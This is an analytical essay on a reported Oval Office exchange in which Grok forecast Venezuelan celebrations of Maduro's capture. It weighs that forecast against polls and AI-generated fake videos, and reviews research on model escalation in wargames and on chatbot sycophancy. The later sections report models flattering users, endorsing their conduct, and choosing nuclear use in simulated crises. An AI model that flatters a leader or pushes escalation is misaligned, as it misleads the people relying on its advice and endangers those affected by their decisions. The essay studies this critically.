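AtlasIntel found a gap of 30 points between Venezuelans abroad and those at home. An American president is much more likely to meet Venezuelans in Florida than in Caracas, and could easily conclude that the whole country wanted an invasion. Grok could have corrected that impression, since Al Jazeera published the Datanálisis figures on 5 December and a chatbot with live search could have found them. TIME paraphrased Grok's answer in one sentence, so nobody outside the room knows whether the answer mentioned the polls.

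The January surveys give different figures for how many people opposed the capture. Premise reached people with smartphones and weighted its sample only by age and sex. Gold Glove also checked that its respondents' reported votes in 2024 matched the independent counts, which makes its sample more trustworthy. But its respondents had to answer a stranger in person while Maduro's security services were still in place. CSIS's *Venezuelans Welcome U.S. Intervention, But Hope for a Rapid Democratic Transition Post-Maduro* (2026), which Gold Glove's Mark Feierstein co-wrote, says that more than two-thirds of respondents felt little or no comfort discussing politics with neighbours, while government supporters were mostly at ease. Fear would therefore tend to hide approval of the raid, so true approval could be higher than 55%. AtlasIntel recruits people while they browse the web, and its *La intervención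 de EE.UU. en Venezuela* (2026) argues that anonymity avoids this problem.

In the Gold Glove poll, 86% of people who identified with the opposition and half of the independents supported the capture, compared with only 7% of Chavistas, the followers of the socialist movement that Hugo Chávez founded. None of the pollsters asked whether people had celebrated. Still, more than half of the country approved of its president's capture, so it is safe to assume that many people were glad.

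### Celebrations, real and artificial

Venezuela was more subdued than the polls might suggest. Fortune (2026) described an "anxious quiet" in Caracas the day after the raid, with a mix of joy and trepidation, and dozens of shops, restaurants and churches still closed. New Lines Magazine's *After Maduro's Capture, Venezuelans Now Live in Fear and Uncertainty* reported that many Venezuelans abroad celebrated while those at home worried that things would stay the same or get worse. Pro-government paramilitaries guarded the entrance to a Caracas neighbourhood on the day of the raid. People afraid of armed men may stay indoors even if they are pleased, so quiet streets don't disprove Grok's forecast.

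Fake material made the reaction harder to judge. *Democrats Trying to Get Hold of Trump's Grok Conversations* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that AI-generated misinformation spread widely on social media after the attack and reinforced the idea that Venezuelans saw Trump as a hero. It included videos of celebrations that never happened. Anyone who checked the forecast by scrolling through X in January would have found more confirmation than really existed. Grok also searches X, so a user who asked it that week whether Venezuelans were celebrating could have got an answer based partly on posts about fabricated videos.

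### How little one right answer proves

Anyone who followed Venezuelan politics could have made the same forecast. According to CSIS, observers of the July 2024 election collected tallies from more than 80% of the vote, which showed the opposition candidate with 67% and Maduro with 30%. Maduro stayed in office anyway, and many of the people who had voted against him would be happy to see him go.

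The wording also made the forecast hard to get wrong. Venezuela has more than 25 million people. If only one in ten had celebrated, that would still have been more than 2.5 million, which most people would call "many".

Suppose Trump wanted to use the answer to find out whether Grok was a well-informed adviser or a flatterer that tells presidents what they hope to hear. Before asking, he considers the two equally likely. A well-informed adviser would predict celebrations 90% of the time, because the evidence points that way. A flatterer would predict them 80% of the time, because a president who is considering a raid would like to hear it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

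chance that Grok is well informed = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The correct answer raises the chance that Trump had a good adviser from 50% to 53%. The figures of 90% and 80% are only illustrative, but if a flatterer is almost as likely as a good adviser to give an answer, hearing it is weak evidence of a good adviser. Each further success of the same kind multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two figures, 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so Trump would need 19 in a row to be 90% sure that he had a good adviser.

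A better test of an adviser is a question whose true answer is unwelcome. In December 2025, Trump could have asked whether most people in Venezuela supported an American attack. The Datanálisis and AtlasIntel polls both suggested that they did not. If a well-informed adviser would answer "no" 90% of the time and a flatterer only 20%, and Trump initially considered the two equally likely, hearing "no" would raise the probability that his adviser was well informed from 50% to 82%.

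According to the unnamed officials TIME cited, Trump instead concluded from the easy question that Grok was "ingenious". Bot Mutiny also quotes TIME's report that he had "marveled at AI's capabilities" since returning to office, so he may already have been inclined to think so.

### What the question left out

Even a perfect forecast of public joy would not have settled whether Trump should order the raid, because people can welcome an outcome and still suffer from how it came about.

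Wilkins gives the raid's death toll as 100, a figure from Venezuela's interior minister. *Aftermath of US intervention*, a page from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), lists a February report in which Venezuela confirmed the deaths of 47 of its troops. Both figures come from the Venezuelan government, which has an interest in the count, and they may not cover the same groups of people. Fortune's article shows residents looking at a damaged apartment complex in Catia La Mar, on the coast near Caracas. Neighbours said American strikes had hit the complex.

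The raid was also legally doubtful. There was a dispute over Congress's war powers, and the United Nations Charter forbids countries to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Popular support inside Venezuela would not be another exception. Several governments condemned the raid as a violation of Venezuela's sovereignty, including Brazil, Mexico and Colombia, whose cooperation the United States needs on migration and drugs.

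Grok's largest omission was who would govern next. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, took over with American backing. In an AtlasIntel poll that Political Wire (2026) reported in January, 14% of residents wanted her to lead the country and 51.6% wanted the opposition leader María Corina Machado. Trump had said Machado lacked the support to rule. In the Gold Glove poll, 68% wanted elections within a year.

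Venezuelans soon turned against this arrangement. By April, almost 90% disapproved of Trump's support for Rodríguez, according to *Poll finds Venezuelans' view of Delcy Rodríguez — and Trump's support of her* (Padgett, 2026). Diario Las Américas' *María Corina Machado consolida su respaldo popular, según encuestadora AtlasIntel* put disapproval of Rodríguez herself at 64.5% in early August, the highest AtlasIntel had recorded. In October she had 19% of voting intentions to Machado's 52%, according to La República's *Machado encabeza encuestas mientras se reanudan negociaciones respaldadas por EE.UU* (2026).

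Runrun.es' *Trump insiste en que en Venezuela lo aman, pero su aprobación cayó* (2026) reports that Meganálisis measured Trump's approval in Venezuela at 92.2% in January and 6.1% in October. The firm blamed the drop on ten months of keeping Maduro's movement in power, worsening living conditions and a policy centred on oil. The day before it published the results, Trump told reporters that Venezuelans loved the Americans for recovering the country's refineries.

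The size of that fall is open to doubt. The January figure is very close to the 92% who told Meganálisis they were grateful for Maduro's removal, and people can be grateful for one act without approving of a president. Meganálisis also tends to report more lopsided results than other firms. It gave Machado 95.4% in a two-way race with Rodríguez, while Gold Glove had put the opposition ahead by 67% to 25% in January. But there were warning signs even in the January survey, in which most people thought Trump cared more about oil than human rights (WLRN, 2026).

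A good adviser would have told Trump in December that many Venezuelans would celebrate Maduro's removal, and then asked what he planned to do afterward. Nobody could be sure that Rodríguez would take over, but Trump could have asked how Venezuelans would react if Maduro's deputies stayed in office, and as far as anyone has reported, he didn't.

### What chatbots recommend when the question is force

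Trump reportedly asked Grok for a forecast. If he or another official asks a chatbot whether to attack, the answer may depend heavily on which one they use. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios and collected more than 66,000 answers. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

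The models also often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An American president might therefore get more aggressive advice than a Chinese leader would in the same position. This may be because the training text contains a great deal about American military interventions.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models more freedom. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model surrendered or gave way completely, however badly it was losing.

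Those results are alarming, but playing a leader in a fictional nuclear crisis is different from answering a president's questions. A model may treat the exercise as a story or a strategy game in which nobody dies. The scenarios were also designed to pressure the players. The 2025 benchmark is closer to real advice, though the models it tested are now several generations old.

Neither study included Grok, so there is no basis for calling it more or less warlike than its rivals until someone runs it through the same scenarios.

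### Flattery and deference

Research on sycophancy is more relevant to the Oval Office session, because Trump spent much of it asking about his own presidency. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe et al., 2025) compared how 11 models and human respondents reacted to people's descriptions of their own behaviour. The models endorsed the behaviour 50% more often than the humans did.

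The same study included two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became surer that they had been right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so admiration for a chatbot is poor evidence that its advice is good. Personal quarrels differ greatly from foreign policy, but a leader who already favours a raid could plausibly react in the same way.

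People also differ in how readily they defer to a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after receiving advice, sometimes from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A president who has used a chatbot a few times and been impressed could well belong to the middle group.

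The experiment doesn't show how Trump weighs advice. He has access to intelligence agencies and diplomats, while the participants had only their own first guess. But those officials may find it harder to object if the president has already heard a confident answer that he likes.

### The case for asking a chatbot

Presidents get bad advice from people too. Aides who depend on a president for their jobs may avoid telling him that a plan is foolish, and a small circle of loyalists can leave him with a narrow range of opinions. A chatbot has no job to lose, and it can set out the view from Bogotá or Beijing in seconds. It will also produce arguments against a plan as readily as for it if the user asks. Trump could have used Grok this way in December to learn about the 55% who opposed an attack and their reasons.

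Recent models also forecast nearly as well as professional forecasters, so it is reasonable to consult one about how a foreign public will react. But forecasting contests require a probability and a question with a clear outcome. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Organisers average the scores over many questions to reduce the effect of luck. Nobody can score "many would probably celebrate", because it gives neither a probability nor a threshold for "many".

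The Korea Times noted that no evidence shows Grok determined the operation. Wilkins writes that Grok had "evidently convinced" Trump he would be hailed as a hero, and describes a "weeks-long mind meld" between them. That goes well beyond TIME's account of a single meeting and a forecast that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. By December, Trump had sent an aircraft carrier and thousands of troops to the Caribbean and had publicly said that attacks on land would follow.

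White House staff could make such sessions more useful with little effort by asking for a probability, phrasing the question so that it doesn't reveal the president's preferred answer, and having the chatbot make the strongest case against the plan. For Venezuela, after asking about celebrations, they could have asked how people would feel ten months later if the same party still ran the country.
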